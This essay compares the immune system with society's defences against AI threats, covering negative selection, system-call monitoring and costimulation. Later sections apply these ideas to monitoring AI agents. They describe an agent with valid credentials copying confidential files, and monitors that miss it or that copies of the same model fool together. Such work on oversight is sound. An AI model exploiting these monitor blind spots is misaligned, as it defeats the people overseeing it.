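# Immune systems as a model for society's defence against AI threats

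## How biological immunity works and how it is compared with society's defences

The immune system is the set of barriers, cells and molecules with which an animal resists infection. Computer scientists have long compared it with computer security. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) traces the comparison to 1987, when the term "computer virus" appeared. More recently, some researchers and policy writers have extended the comparison to a whole society's defences against harmful AI, which could mean several kinds of threat. People can use AI to break into computer systems, to help make or release a dangerous pathogen, or to persuade and deceive on a mass scale. AI agents, meaning AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools, permissions and often memory, can also act against their operators' wishes.

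How far the comparison holds depends on how the body defends itself, and an ordinary case of influenza shows most parts of the immune system at work.

### One infection, from first contact to memory

The body's first defences against a virus are barriers that work without identifying it. *Introduction to immunology and immune disorders* (Marshall, Upton and colleagues, 2024) describes how mucus in the airways traps the virus and small moving hairs sweep it out, while the skin and stomach acid do similar work elsewhere.

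A virus that enters a cell of the airway lining meets innate immunity, the inherited, fast defence that reacts to general signs of infection. Its sensors are pattern-recognition receptors, proteins that bind to structures that many microbes share and the body's own cells lack. A fairly small number of genes encode these receptors, and the genes stay the same throughout life, according to W. W. Norton's *Principles of innate immunity*, part of the textbook *Janeway's Immunobiology*. Such a small set can work because evolution has conserved its targets, such as components of the bacterial cell wall. Some receptors respond to damage instead. The molecule ATP, for example, normally stays inside cells, so its presence outside them suggests damage. The danger model of immunity builds on signals of this kind.

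The body detects influenza by the viral RNA inside infected cells. *The role of cell-mediated immunity against influenza* (Janssens, Joye and colleagues, 2022) describes how cells then release interferons, which put tissue into an antiviral state, and other signalling proteins that cause inflammation and attract more immune cells. Natural killer cells destroy infected cells, and scavenger cells such as macrophages clear away the remains. Inflammation is useful but unpleasant, since the body's own signals cause the fever and loss of appetite.

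Meanwhile, dendritic cells just below the airway surface pick up pieces of the virus and carry them to a lymph node. There they display the pieces to lymphocytes, the white blood cells of adaptive immunity. This slower defence learns to recognise a particular invader and remembers it. Immunologists call whatever a detector recognises an antigen. For a T cell, one of the two main kinds of lymphocyte, the antigen here is a fragment of viral protein. *Bidirectional Communication Between the Innate and Adaptive Immune Systems* lists three signals that a new T cell needs from the dendritic cell before it activates: the displayed fragment, a set of costimulatory molecules, and cytokines (signalling proteins). Costimulation, the requirement of a second, independent signal, makes the adaptive response depend on evidence that the innate system has already gathered.

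The adaptive response works by clonal selection. Before an infection begins, a partly random genetic process gives each lymphocyte its own receptor. When an antigen appears, the few cells whose receptors fit it multiply. Among B cells, the lymphocytes that make antibodies, the copies also mutate and compete, which improves the fit.

Within days the enlarged T-cell population reaches the lungs, where killer T cells destroy infected cells. Helper T cells support the B cells, whose antibodies bind to the virus's surface and can stop it from entering new cells.

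Random receptors are hazardous because some will fit the body's own proteins. Two mechanisms help the immune system avoid attacking the body, which is called tolerance. The thymus, an organ in the chest, destroys most young T cells that bind strongly to the body's proteins, and regulatory T cells restrain the ones that escape. When tolerance fails, autoimmune disease can follow. Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won a Nobel Prize for discovering regulatory T cells, according to Karolinska Institutet's *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2025).

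Once the virus has gone, the immune response has to stop. According to Janssens and colleagues, 90 to 95 per cent of the T cells specific to influenza then die. The rest become long-lived memory cells in the airway. If the same virus returns, memory cells respond faster and more strongly, sometimes before the person notices any symptoms. A vaccine produces this memory without the disease by exposing the immune system to an inactivated microbe, one of its proteins, or messenger RNA from which the body makes such a protein.

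### Why the body keeps both a fast and a slow defence

According to the timetable in W. W. Norton's textbook, the innate response starts within minutes and lasts for days. T cells begin to recognise antigen within hours, but working T cells and antibodies take days to form and then stay active for weeks. Memory appears after days to weeks and can last for life. The BioNumbers entry *Duration of early induced innate immunity response*, which reproduces figures from an older edition of the same book, lists the second, inflammatory stage of innate defence as lasting from 4 to 96 hours after infection, roughly the period before the adaptive response takes effect.

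The adaptive immune response takes time because matching cells are rare. Forrest and Beauchemin (2007), in *Computer immunology*, cite an estimate of about ten million distinct B-cell clones in one person, and reckon that between a hundred and a thousand of them fit a given infection well enough to take part. These few must divide many times before they can affect the infection, and the host depends on innate defence until then.

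Innate defence is not enough on its own, though. W. W. Norton's *Elements of the Immune System and Their Roles in Defense* notes that microbes reproduce and evolve faster than their hosts. Inherited receptors change only over many generations of the host, too slowly to keep up. The immune system must also detect more patterns than there are genes. Forrest and colleagues quote an estimate of some 10<sup>16</sup> patterns and put the genome at about 10<sup>5</sup> genes. Later counts of human protein-coding genes are nearer 20,000, which makes the mismatch worse. No genome could encode a separate receptor for each pattern, so the body generates receptors at random and keeps those that prove useful.

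A purely adaptive defence would be slow, and it would also fail because it could not tell harmful targets from harmless ones. Its receptors are generated at random, so one may fit a food protein as easily as a virus. The innate system supplies the evidence that a microbe is present.

Innate immunity is also much older than adaptive immunity. It first appeared in invertebrates, while adaptive immunity first appeared in jawed vertebrates, according to *Immune system ontogeny*. Most animal species therefore live without lymphocytes like those of humans, which is relevant to any proposal for society that relies entirely on learning from attacks. Marshall and colleagues list innate immunity as having no memory, but *Infection-induced trained immunity* deals with a form of memory in innate defence, so the division between the two systems is not perfectly sharp.

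### The proposed counterparts

Engineers first matched these terms to parts of a computer network, and the middle column below follows their usage. The right-hand column extends each term to a society facing AI, where the matches are looser and open to dispute.

| In the body | In computer security | In a society facing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | One computer, or a network of computers that trust each other | A society with its institutions, infrastructure and AI systems |
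| Self | Legitimate users, uncorrupted data, normal program behaviour | Authorised and lawful activity by people, firms and AI agents |
| Pathogen | Virus, worm or intruder | An AI-enabled cyberattack, an engineered microbe, a persuasion campaign, an agent working against its operator |
| Detector (lymphocyte or innate receptor) | A program that watches for abnormal behaviour | Security teams, disease surveillance, content moderators, AI models that monitor other models |
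| Antibody | A signature that matches one known attack | A specific remedy: a software patch, a diagnostic test, a rebuttal, a revoked permission |
| Inflammation | Automatic slowing of a suspect program or of new connections | Fast, general and costly measures: rate limits, suspended accounts, isolated networks, paused agents |
| Memory | Stored signatures and long-lived detectors | Incident databases, updated detection rules, experienced staff |
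| Vaccine | Shared records of known threats, applied before an attack arrives | Patches installed in advance, rehearsed attacks, warnings about manipulation before people meet it |

The comparison is hardest to apply in the row for self. Forrest and colleagues point out that even on a single network, a detector must learn to accept new users and new programs as legitimate changes. A society changes faster than a network, and nobody has the authority to write down all of its normal behaviour. Persuasion is the hardest case, because a manipulative message uses the same words and images as honest speech. Microbes and bodies are also built from the same kind of material, proteins, but the body can rely on protein fragments that generally differ between the two.

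An AI agent that turns against its operator doesn't fit well in the pathogen row. It starts on the inside with valid permissions, so it is more like a cancerous cell than an infection. Forrest and Beauchemin draw a similar parallel between malfunctioning software and misbehaving cells. In biological misuse, the engineered microbe would face real immune systems as well as society's defences, so a vaccine would literally be part of society's defence.

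Authors also disagree about what the body corresponds to. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) applies immunology to alignment, the work of making AI models act as people intend. It compares the body to a single model rather than a whole society, so defences distributed throughout the body correspond to detection distributed through the model's layers. It also compares vaccines and herd immunity to open databases of known vulnerabilities. The same biological term can refer to a check inside one neural network or to a public institution, so readers can't judge a proposal until they know which is meant.

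### The design principles of 1997

The fullest early list of lessons comes from Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*. The three computer scientists, then at the University of New Mexico, began from a complaint about their own field. Traditional security assumed that people could specify a correct policy, write correct programs and configure systems correctly. In practice, they argued, all three assumptions are false, because vendors, administrators and users keep changing the system. A defence should therefore expect its own parts to be faulty, as the body's does. They named eleven principles:

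- Distributability: lymphocytes detect infection locally, without central coordination, so the defence has no single point of failure.
- Multiple layers: no one mechanism gives complete security, and different mechanisms in combination can give a high degree of it. The authors grant that security engineers already knew this.
- Diversity: if systems differ, or if their detectors do, a weakness in one is less likely to be a weakness in all.
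- Disposability: the body can replace any cell, because it produces new ones as old ones die. Software processes could come and go in the same way.
- Automated response and self-repair: the body removes pathogens and regenerates damaged cells without outside help. Computers will need to deal with most security problems automatically as networks get faster, though the authors did not necessarily want them to be as independent as that.
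- No secure layer, which the paper's abstract calls "no trusted components": pathogens can attack immune cells too, but other immune cells can then act against the compromised ones. Mutual protection takes the place of a core that everyone has to trust.
- Dynamically changing coverage: the body cannot hold a detector for every pathogen at once, so it keeps a random sample in circulation and constantly renews it. The longer an infection lasts, the likelier it is that some detector will find it.
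- Identity via behaviour: a cell shows what it is by displaying fragments of the proteins inside it, whereas a computer user proves identity with a secret such as a password.
- Anomaly detection: the defence must be able to react to an intruder that it has never met.
- Imperfect detection: a less specific detector covers more pathogens and is less efficient against each. Accepting that trade gives the defence more freedom in how it spends its resources.
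- The numbers game: pathogens multiply, so detectors must multiply as well. Attackers who trade their tools online can turn one success into thousands of compromised machines, and conventional defences of the time had no equivalent.

If a company's AI agents and their monitors all run on copies of one model, an input that fools one may well fool the others, in which case they do little to protect each other. Reis and La Cava similarly recommend that developers check a model with methods different from those they used to align it. Otherwise, training may just move the faults to places the check does not cover.

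Disposability applies less well to society's defences. Somayaji and colleagues considered a network in which special "lymphocyte" machines isolate, reboot or shut down any computer that behaves oddly. They noted that this requires most of the computers to be interchangeable. A data centre may come close to meeting that requirement, but hospitals and electricity grids do not, and people are not replaceable.

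### Metaphor, source of designs, argument

People who invoke the immune system may be doing any of three things with it, and each needs a different amount of evidence.

As a metaphor, the comparison provides vocabulary and draws attention to defences that planners might overlook. It can remind a planner who thinks only about keeping attackers out that the body also has defences against pathogens that get in. The metaphor can be useful without being exact, and Reis and La Cava say explicitly that the fields do not correspond one to one.

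Engineers can use immunology as a source of designs, taking a mechanism from it and then building and measuring their own version. Once they have the idea, they may no longer need the biology. Forrest and colleagues held that correct underlying principles matter more than an obvious surface likeness, and their own designs vary in how closely they follow the immune system. Negative selection algorithms, which generate random detectors and discard those that match normal data, copy the thymus quite closely. Their monitor for running programs borrows little more than the idea of a telltale fragment, which here is a short sequence of the requests a program makes to the operating system. By 2007 this kind of monitoring was, in Forrest and Beauchemin's judgement, the most mature application of the analogy to computer security, and a company was selling a product based on it.

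The third use is an argument that because immune systems keep animals alive, a defence with the same structure will keep a society safe. This holds only if the conditions that make the body's design succeed also exist in society, and some of them do not. The body's defence has in effect one goal, survival. Somayaji and colleagues note that computer security must also provide confidentiality, accountability and provable correctness, and that the immune system's failure to protect secrets and privacy is probably the most important limitation of the analogy. The objection is stronger for a society, because it owes people a hearing before it acts against them, and the immune system has no equivalent step before a lymphocyte kills an infected cell.

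The immune system also succeeds partly by protecting populations rather than every individual. People inherit different versions of the molecules that display antigen, so a pathogen that escapes detection in one person may be caught in another. The species survives this way even though some of its members die. A society facing a catastrophic attack is in the position of an individual, with no guarantee of surviving.

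Engineering results still had not closed the gap when Forrest and Beauchemin reviewed the field, ten years after the list of principles. Early network security systems had raised too many false alarms. To reduce them, designers had added activation thresholds and a costimulation step, in which a human operator supplied the second signal. Many systems had borrowed only the highest-level concepts from biology, and no working system yet combined all the elements.

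## Recognising what does not belong

The thymus removes most T cells that would attack the body, so whatever the surviving cells bind to is probably foreign. The body can therefore recognise invaders it has never encountered. Computer scientists copied this procedure in the 1990s and called it negative selection. In their version, intrusions and altered data count as nonself.

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994). Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Most virus scanners at the time searched for patterns taken from known viruses, so they missed new ones. Negative selection needs a good description of what is normal rather than a description of the attack.

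### How negative selection works

The 1994 method has four steps:

1. Write self as strings. The program cuts the data it protects, such as a file, into segments of equal length, usually strings of bits.
2. Generate random strings of the same length as candidate detectors.
3. Compare each candidate with every self string and discard it if it matches any of them. Continue until enough candidates have survived.
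4. Keep comparing the data with the surviving detectors. None of them matched the original data, so any match means that something has changed.

Two long strings are almost never identical, so the method needs a looser definition of a match. Forrest and colleagues used the r-contiguous-bits rule, under which two strings match if they agree in at least r adjacent positions. The rule comes from theoretical immunology, where it models the partial fit between a receptor and a protein fragment. A detector becomes more specific as r increases, and when r equals the full length of the string, it matches only an identical string.

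A small example in the paper uses four-bit strings and r = 2. Self consists of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1000 fails because it agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, and 1100 fails because it agrees with 0000 in the last two. The candidate 1101 doesn't agree with any self string in two adjacent positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus changes 0000 to 0100, the detector matches the altered string in its second and third positions and the program raises an alarm.

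The paper acknowledges that the method works only if the data is clean when the program generates the detectors and self stays fairly stable afterwards.

### What the detectors cost

Three formulas give the cost. For bit strings of length l, the probability that two random strings match is approximately

P<sub>m</sub> ≈ 2<sup>−r</sup> [(l − r)/2 + 1].

Let P<sub>f</sub> be the accepted chance of missing a random foreign string, and N<sub>s</sub> the number of self strings. Then

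detectors needed ≈ −ln(P<sub>f</sub>) / P<sub>m</sub>

candidates to generate ≈ detectors needed / (1 − P<sub>m</sub>)<sup>N<sub>s</sub></sup>.

The second formula doesn't contain N<sub>s</sub>, so the number of detectors can in theory stay the same however much data they protect. The third formula shows that producing those detectors takes more work as self grows. A candidate survives only if it misses every self string, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of self strings.

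Take strings of 49 bits with r = 12, the values in a later network experiment, and accept a 10 per cent chance of a miss. Then P<sub>m</sub> is about 0.0048, and the program needs about 480 detectors. The number of candidates depends heavily on the size of self:

| Self strings | Candidates to generate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 57,000 |
| 2,000 | about 6.8 million |
| 3,000 | about 800 million |
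| 3,900 | about 59 billion |

Each further thousand self strings multiplies the work by nearly 120.

A designer can avoid most of this growth by making the detectors more specific as self gets larger. Forrest and colleagues showed that the number of candidates is lowest when P<sub>m</sub> is about 1/N<sub>s</sub>. For 3,000 self strings, that means raising r from 12 to 16, and the formulas then give about 19,000 candidates instead of 800 million. But the program then needs about 8,600 detectors instead of 480, because each one covers less. Since that is more than the number of self strings, a designer might ask why the program shouldn't just store the self strings.

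The formulas behind all of these figures treat each detector as having the same chance of catching a foreign string whatever the other detectors cover, and they treat the self strings as unrelated to one another. Neither assumption is quite true. In the 1994 tests, the formulas predicted that 46 detectors would miss 9.4 per cent of random changes. The detectors missed 8.5 per cent when self had 8 strings but 15.7 per cent when it had 128. *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection* (D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman, 1997) explains that this happens because, as self grows, fewer candidate detectors survive and the survivors overlap more.

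The same paper shows that the number of detectors can't stay constant as self grows. Detectors that separate self from nonself must contain information about self, and a larger random self contains more information. For 49-bit strings and a 10 per cent miss rate, the paper's lower bound is about 200 detectors for 3,000 self strings and about 680 for 10,000. The second bound is above the 480 detectors that the simple formula gives.

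Normal connections on a real network, however, resemble one another, so they rule out many of the same candidate detectors. Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, found that a structured self could need up to a thousand times fewer attempts per detector than a random one. The table above is therefore pessimistic for an actual network.

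### Why each machine held different detectors

Forrest and colleagues applied the principle of diversity by giving every protected site its own random set of detectors. Because the sets are independent, two sites that each miss an intrusion 10 per cent of the time will both miss it only 1 per cent of the time. Each site can therefore use a small and fairly poor set.

Random detectors alone don't remove every shared weakness, because some foreign strings escape every possible detector. D'haeseleer and colleagues call these strings holes. Stibor's *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2006) gives a small example with r = 3 and two self strings, 0001 and 1000. To catch the foreign string 1001, a detector must begin with 100 or end with 001. The first kind also matches 1000 and the second also matches 0001, so negative selection discards both. Generating more detectors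 or adding machines that use the same matching rule doesn't help.

One remedy is for each machine to rearrange the bits of every string in its own fixed order before it looks for matches. If a machine's order turns the example's self strings into 0010 and 0100 and the foreign string into 0110, then 0111 is a valid detector for the foreign string. Machines that use different orders have different holes. This imitates the way the molecules that display antigen vary from person to person.

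### Tests on files, programs and a network

In the first tests, Forrest and colleagues infected a small program file with a simple computer virus called Timid. Two detectors found the infection 73 per cent of the time, and ten found it in essentially every trial. The infection was easy to detect because the virus added 300 bytes to the file. In another test, they changed a single character in a compiled program, and 100 detectors found the change only 76 per cent of the time.

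A file is easy to treat as "self" because it mostly stays the same. Running programs are harder, and in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked for something equally stable in them. They chose system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Lecture slides from the University of Texas illustrate the method with a window that moves along the list of calls and records each group of four, such as open, read, write, mmap. The monitor collects the groups that occur during a period of normal use, and later raises an alarm if too large a share of a program's groups are new.

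In the 1996 experiments, this definition of normal was stable for standard Unix programs, and the monitor detected several common intrusions involving the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by running a program through as many of its ordinary uses as possible and by recording it while people worked with it. The monitor in the slides stores the normal groups and needs no random detectors.

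The fullest test of negative selection took place on a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, Hofmeyr and Forrest defined self as the connections that normally occur. They wrote each connection as a 49-bit string containing the two computers' addresses and the type of service, such as email. Over 50 days they logged 2.3 million connections. They removed traffic to web and file servers, which have no stable pattern because they constantly contact new computers. The remaining 1.5 million connections contained only 3,900 different strings.

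Each computer had 100 detectors with r = 12. A new detector spent four days in a learning period, and the system deleted it if it matched anything during that time. This process replaced the thymus and let the system keep learning while it ran. A mature detector raised an alarm only after ten matches, and the system deleted it if a human operator did not confirm the alarm within a day. The system also deleted ordinary detectors at random, after about two weeks on average, so that gaps in coverage kept moving.

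The researchers then replayed seven real incidents from the same network. Most were probes for weak points, and at least one involved a break-in. The system detected all seven, with an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. Intrusion-detection specialists at the time considered fewer than ten a day very low.

Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Immunity by Design*, an earlier report on the system, measures the effects of its parts separately. The system raised 74 false alarms a day without the ten-match threshold or the operator's confirmation, 8 with the threshold alone, and 4 with both. The report also added an eighth, artificial incident, in which attackers already inside the network made 200 random connections. When every machine used the same bit order, the system detected seven of the eight incidents. When each machine used a different order, it detected all eight, and the average share of an incident's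 traffic that it flagged rose from 28 to 43 per cent, where the maximum possible was 61 per cent.

These are good results for 100 short strings per computer, but seven or eight incidents on one university network is a small sample. The 1.76 figure also comes from a simulation that drew normal traffic at random from the 3,900 recorded strings, always with the same probabilities. The figure therefore measures the rate of false alarms on a network whose normal behaviour does not change, where nobody installs new software or changes jobs.

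### Stibor's case against negative selection

Thomas Stibor began his doctorate at the Technical University of Darmstadt hoping to build an intrusion detector from negative selection. By the end, he had concluded that the method was unsuitable for intrusion detection and for anomaly detection in general. He complained that researchers in the field kept comparing versions of negative selection with each other, never with established methods from statistics and machine learning.

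His first objection is the amount of computation required. He imagined a network of 254 computers that all connect to 254 outside servers on 500 ports, which gives about 32 million self strings. With r = 12, a program would have to generate about 10<sup>66,781</sup> candidates to find a single detector.

The number is correct but somewhat unfair. Real networks are sparser than his example. When Hofmeyr added a second network, for a total of 120 computers, the number of self strings rose only to about 7,500. Nobody would keep r at 12 for a self of 32 million strings, either. With r = 28, the 1994 formulas give about 210 million candidates for a 10 per cent miss rate, which a computer can manage. But r = 28 would also require about 54 million detectors, so a plain list of the self strings would be shorter. The method therefore avoids exponential growth in candidates only by giving up much of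 its compactness.

D'haeseleer and colleagues had already proposed another way to reduce the computation, an algorithm that constructs valid detectors directly instead of guessing. With l and r fixed, its running time grows in proportion to the size of self. Stibor replied that all such algorithms known to him needed time or memory that grew as 2<sup>r</sup>, and that realistic attack signatures are 80 bits or longer, which would require a large r. He suspected that no algorithm could list all the detectors much faster, but said he had not proved it.

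His second objection concerns coverage. Holes can be useful, because no training period includes every legitimate event, and an unseen legitimate event will set off a false alarm unless it falls in a hole. Good holes therefore lie close to known self strings. Stibor tested where holes form by converting points on a plane to 16-bit strings. With a suitable r, the holes formed in sensible places, but when he shuffled the bits, the holes scattered across the whole space.

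D'haeseleer and colleagues had already noted that holes near self are useful when small deviations are harmless, and dangerous when an attack closely resembles normal data, as viral code in a program file does. In Hofmeyr's measurements on network traffic, varied representations improved detection by up to a factor of three when the foreign strings were close to self. Stibor's result doesn't overturn Hofmeyr's, because Stibor's points were artificial, but it does suggest that machines with different holes will also have different false alarms.

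The third objection is that negative selection performs worse than ordinary statistical methods. Stibor tested a variant in which self and nonself are points in a space of many dimensions and each detector is a sphere. He used the KDD data set, a standard collection of network connections, each described by 41 numbers. Negative selection detected under 3 per cent of the attacks, while two statistical methods that model the normal data, the one-class support vector machine and the Parzen window, detected over 99 per cent.

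The algorithm failed because, in 41 dimensions, the space of possible abnormal points is vastly larger than the region of normal ones, and spherical detectors fill it badly. The algorithm used sampling to estimate how much of the space its detectors covered, and it stopped after making one or two because it wrongly put their coverage at 99 per cent. Stibor concluded that modelling the normal data makes more sense than filling the space around it.

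His experiment also has a weakness, because he measured each method's false alarms on the same normal connections he had used to train it. A program that memorised its training data and flagged everything else would have scored perfectly, and the best performer did little more than that. The very low false-alarm rates are therefore little guide to how the statistical methods would handle new legitimate traffic. Negative selection still performed poorly, because it failed to detect the attacks. On data sets with few dimensions, however, it did better than the statistical methods.

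### What became of the approach

Negative selection inspired a good deal of research, but system-call monitoring was the line of work that lasted in practical security. Researchers later extended the original method, tried other ways of modelling the data, and developed responses that slow a suspect program down instead of stopping it. *The evolution of system-call monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reviews this line of work.

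Anomaly detection systems today still learn what is normal from examples and flag departures from it. They usually model the normal data directly, as Stibor recommended, and rarely generate random detectors. Hofmeyr built on an earlier program, Network Security Monitor, that already watched for unusual connections, so the general idea did not come from immunology. The immune comparison mainly added an architecture of distributed, varied and constantly renewed detectors. That architecture does not depend on negative selection, so a designer could combine it with a statistical model.

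### When normal behaviour changes

Every system described here assumes that self either stays the same or changes slowly. Hofmeyr tested what happens when self changes quickly. He trained detectors on one week of traffic, which contained 869 different strings, and then exposed them to the full set of 3,900. False alarms began at more than 1,000 a day and fell below 100 after a week. After twelve weeks, the best versions, which let old matches expire, produced between 2 and 4 a day.

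The system did recover, but what counted as normal had changed only once and then stayed fixed. The system was also weaker while it recovered. Detectors that raised false alarms died, and their replacements had to complete a learning period before they could detect anything. With a learning period of four weeks, almost a quarter of all detectors were out of action at the worst point. If what counts as normal changes faster than detectors mature, many detectors will always be out of action.

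A shorter learning period returns detectors to service sooner but produces more false alarms, because a new detector sees less of what is normal. In the network experiment, cutting the period from four days to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day. A longer period increases the risk that an intrusion occurs while the detectors are learning and they come to tolerate it, so no length avoids both errors.

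AI is likely to make this problem worse for a society, because it changes what people and firms do in many areas at once. For example, a bank's customers may start using AI agents to pay bills and compare accounts. The agents may log in at night, work through dozens of pages in a minute and never hesitate over a form, which until recently were reasonable signs of fraud. The bank will block honest customers if it keeps its old model of how customers behave, but a model retrained on recent data will accept rapid automated access, including access by criminals if the data contains enough examples of it.

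The deeper difficulty is that these systems define self by frequency. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledge that they infer the rules of a network from what usually happens on it, which works tolerably well on a small network. In a society, how common a behaviour is doesn't reliably show whether it is harmful. If automated scam calls became more common than genuine ones, a detector trained on call records would treat the scams as self. A similar detector for payments might flag a new charity or a recent immigrant's first transfer home, a form of autoimmunity that harms people who are merely unusual.

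One alternative is to define self by what is permitted. Laws, contracts and access rules don't change just because behaviour does, and someone can be held responsible for them. But they cover only part of life, and most were written for people acting at human speed. If a rule lets a customer open an account, for example, it is unclear whether the customer's AI agent may open 500.

The choice of what to monitor offers a more promising lesson. The New Mexico researchers succeeded with system calls because a program's code limits what it normally does, and they excluded web servers from the network test because web servers had no stable pattern. Society also has some narrow areas of activity where legitimate behaviour is fairly regular and serious harm would have to leave a trace. Plausible examples are orders for synthetic DNA, changes to the controls of a power station and transfers out of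 a pension fund. Detectors that look for the unfamiliar have a reasonable chance of working there, but much less chance in public debate, where a healthy society needs to tolerate new arguments and new speakers.

### An agent with valid credentials

Suppose a company gives an AI agent an account, and the agent uses it to copy confidential files that its task doesn't require. The agent connects from its usual computer to the usual server through the usual service. In Hofmeyr and Forrest's system, that connection is a self string. Negative selection will have discarded every detector that matches it, so the system can't raise an alarm however many detectors it has. The same is true of a human employee or an intruder with a stolen password. Hofmeyr and Forrest list as a limitation that their system can't always correctly classify events that are legitimate at one time and illegitimate at another.

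A monitor has to look at something other than identity, and the system-call work suggests it could look at sequences of actions. An agent acts through tools, so it leaves a sequence of searches, file accesses, messages and commands. A monitor could learn which short sequences are normal for the agent and flag the ones that aren't. Developers could build the record of normal sequences before deployment by giving the agent thousands of practice tasks, much as the 1998 study exercised Unix programs. If a company runs many copies of one agent, a single record might work for all of them.

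This should work best for agents with narrow jobs. An agent that only processes invoices has little reason to open the personnel files, and a monitor would quickly detect it if it did. But a general-purpose agent might prepare invoices in the morning and search the personnel files in the afternoon because someone asked it to. Its normal behaviour is so varied that a monitor must either tolerate almost everything or raise alarms constantly. The University of Texas slides mention a similar problem with monitoring people's activity, which is that the most unpredictable user is the most important one. Similarly, the agents with the broadest permissions are likely to be the least predictable.

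Updates create another difficulty. When a developer replaces the model inside an agent, the new version may solve the same tasks through different steps, and every copy changes on the same day. That resembles Hofmeyr's jump from 869 strings to 3,900, except that it could happen every few months. A company could first run the new version on practice tasks and retrain the monitor, but if the new version misbehaves during practice, the monitor will learn to treat the misbehaviour as self.

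A monitor for a general-purpose agent should compare the agent's actions with what its current task requires. Reading personnel files is normal during a payroll audit but suspicious during a website redesign. The monitor therefore needs to know the task, who assigned it and what permissions it requires. It may also need a danger signal, meaning evidence of damage or stress, because unfamiliar actions are often harmless and familiar ones can do harm.

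## Deciding when to respond and how strongly

A healthy person swallows foreign proteins at every meal and carries trillions of bacteria in the gut, and the immune system leaves nearly all of them alone. Negative selection doesn't explain this, because food and gut bacteria aren't part of the body and some of the T cells that survive it will match them. Tumours, by contrast, are made almost entirely of the body's own proteins and can still kill. So recognising something as foreign can't be enough to start an attack, and it may not be necessary.

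The main argument against letting an artificial defence attack on recognition alone is that false alarms can far outnumber real ones when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions by AI agents in a day, and ten of those actions are harmful. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it will raise about ten real alarms and 1,000 false ones. If every alarm shut down an agent, about 99 in 100 shutdowns would be mistakes.

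### Infectious or dangerous

Immunologists had long known that an animal injected with a purified foreign protein often barely responds to it. To get a strong response, they mixed the protein with an adjuvant, an additive that in many experiments contained dead bacteria. To explain this, Charles Janeway proposed in *Approaching the Asymptote?* (1989) that the cells that display antigen carry inherited receptors for microbial patterns, and give T cells the second signal only when those receptors bind one. In this infectious-nonself model, the body responds to what is both foreign and microbial. Researchers found such receptors in mammals during the following decade.

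Polly Matzinger's danger model, proposed in *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994), holds instead that the immune system responds to damage, whatever its source. When a cell bursts, it spills ATP, DNA and uric acid into the surrounding tissue, and dendritic cells react to these danger signals. Programmed cell death releases few of them. The tissues therefore control whether a response begins, and the immune system can tolerate a foreign substance that does no damage.

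The two models agree about most infections, since most microbes that make people ill also damage cells. They come apart in less ordinary cases:

| Case | Infectious-nonself model | Danger model | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria in the gut | Response, because they carry microbial patterns | No response while the gut lining is intact | Tolerance |
| A purified protein mixed with alum, an aluminium salt | Little response, because nothing microbial is present | Response, because alum injures cells | A strong antibody response |
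| A new transplant from another person | Little response, because the organ is sterile | Response, because surgery damages tissue | Rejection, unless drugs prevent it |
| A transplant that has fully healed before any T cells meet it | Little response | Little response | Rejection, in experiments on mice |

The last row is the best experimental objection to the danger model. Bingaman and colleagues (2000), in *Vigorous Allograft Rejection in the Absence of Danger*, transplanted tissue into mice that lacked working T cells, waited for the surgical damage to heal, and then gave them T cells. The mice still rejected the grafts. A defender can reply that some tissues, such as skin, always suffer a little damage. But Pradeu and Cooper, in *The danger theory: 20 years later* (2012), complained that "danger" lacks a precise definition. If a theorist can find some danger behind every immune response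 after the fact, no experiment can count against the model.

Some of the early evidence was also questionable, because some proteins that seemed to act as danger signals came from laboratory bacteria, and traces of bacterial material in the samples could have caused the response. Damage alone doesn't explain everything either. A bruise releases danger signals next to many of the body's own proteins, but it rarely leads to autoimmune disease, largely because of negative selection in the thymus. Most immunologists now accept that the body uses both microbial patterns and signs of damage, and that it still needs the thymus.

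A defence for society could also use both kinds of signal. The counterpart of a microbial pattern is a step that many attacks share, such as switching off the logs that record what a program does. The counterpart of a danger signal is harm that has already started, such as a crashed service or money missing from an account. Attackers can't easily avoid producing signs of harm, but these signs come too late to prevent the first harm, which matters if it is severe.

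### The two-signal rule

Peter Bretscher and Melvin Cohn proposed in 1970 that a lymphocyte needs two signals before it acts. In T cells, this requirement is called costimulation. One signal is the match between receptor and antigen. The other comes from B7 proteins on a dendritic cell, which bind to a protein called CD28 on the T cell. A dendritic cell displays B7 in quantity only after it has detected microbes or damage.

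A T cell that finds its match without B7 usually becomes unresponsive, a state immunologists call anergy. This gradually disables T cells that make false matches. The B7 requirement applies mainly at the start of a response. Once a killer T cell is active, it can destroy an infected cell based on the match alone. Requiring more evidence to start a response than for each later attack makes sense when an infection doubles every few hours, but it would be questionable for a police force.

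In the earlier example, suppose a second check confirms 95 per cent of real alarms and only 1 per cent of false ones. False alarms fall from 1,000 a day to ten, and about nine real alarms remain, so roughly half the shutdowns are now correct. However, the defence misses about 6 per cent of harmful actions instead of 1 per cent.

This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A copy of the same model reading the same log might confirm half of the false alarms, leaving 500. B7 is useful because it depends on evidence that the T cell's receptor can't detect.

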